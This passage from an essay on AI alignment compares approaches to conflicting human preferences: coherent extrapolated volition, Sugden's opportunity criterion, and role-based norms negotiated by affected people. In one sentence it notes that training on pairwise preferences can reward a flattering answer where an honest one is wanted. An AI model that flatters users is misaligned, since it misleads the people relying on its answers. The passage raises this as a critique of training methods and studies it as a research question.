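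This is a fair warning about money, but someone who thinks well-being itself should go first to the worse off isn't making this mistake. The argument also assumes that extrapolation gives everyone a utility function and that the AI has a way to choose the weights. Where people's wishes truly conflict, coherent extrapolated volition must therefore either solve the problem of interpersonal comparison or have the AI leave things as they are.

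### Enlarging people's opportunities

Robert Sugden proposes giving people more opportunities instead of trying to satisfy their preferences. Under his opportunity criterion, it is good for people to be able to get whatever they might want, as long as it is feasible and anyone whose cooperation they need is willing. A cafeteria that offers both cake and fruit does well by this standard, even if a customer's choice depends on how the food is displayed. The criterion doesn't require a utility function or a view about which of a person's preferences are the real ones.

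Sugden also showed that a competitive market can do well by this criterion even when people's preferences are inconsistent. If everyone in a group could get something they might want by trading, somebody can profit by arranging the trade. This result is an advance because the usual argument for markets relies on consistent preferences.

The main objection is that people sometimes want fewer opportunities. The smokers who vote in the morning to remove the cigarette machine want to lose one of their own options. Sugden thinks people can take responsibility for what they choose at each moment, even if they later choose differently, so a planner has no reason to side with the morning vote. This is plausible for someone deciding whether to eat cake, but harder to accept for a smoker who has regretted every cigarette for ten years.

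The criterion also rarely settles conflicts between people. A policy is better for both Ann and Bob if it gives each of them every option they would have under another policy, and more. But a tax that pays for Bob's medical care gives Bob more options and Ann fewer. To decide whether Bob's new options are worth more than the ones Ann loses, we again need an interpersonal comparison, this time of opportunities. We can't make that comparison by counting options, because a choice of ten brands of soap is not worth more than access to one operation.

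### Agreeing on norms for roles

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also give up on maximizing combined preferences. They propose that each AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. The people whom a system affects would negotiate and agree on these norms. Different systems would follow different norms, so there would be no need for a single ranking of everything that matters to everybody.

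People can often agree on how someone in a role should behave even when they want different things. Ann and Bob may support opposing political parties and still agree that a librarian should help both of them find books and not reveal what either has read. They can agree on this without comparing the strength of their political preferences, or even having complete ones.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that adding up preferences gives people bad incentives. If the outing with the highest sum wins, Bob can get the beach by claiming to want it twice as much. Also, AI developers currently often train models by asking people which of two responses they prefer and combining the answers. This doesn't separate people's judgements about a particular norm, such as honesty, from their overall preferences. Someone might prefer a flattering answer but think that an assistant should give an honest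 one.

The main objection is that people may not reach an agreement, or may reach an unfair one. Someone who would lose little by walking away from a negotiation usually gets better terms than someone who would lose a lot, so the agreed norms may favour the powerful. We could require terms that everyone would accept under fair conditions, but we would then have to decide what is fair, and people disagree about that too. Their judgements about norms may also change with the wording of the question, as their other preferences do.

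Norms also leave some hard choices open. A hospital's patients and staff might all agree that a system for allocating beds should give priority to whoever needs one most. But if only one bed is free, and Ann is in more pain while Bob is at slightly greater risk, someone still has to judge whose need is greater.
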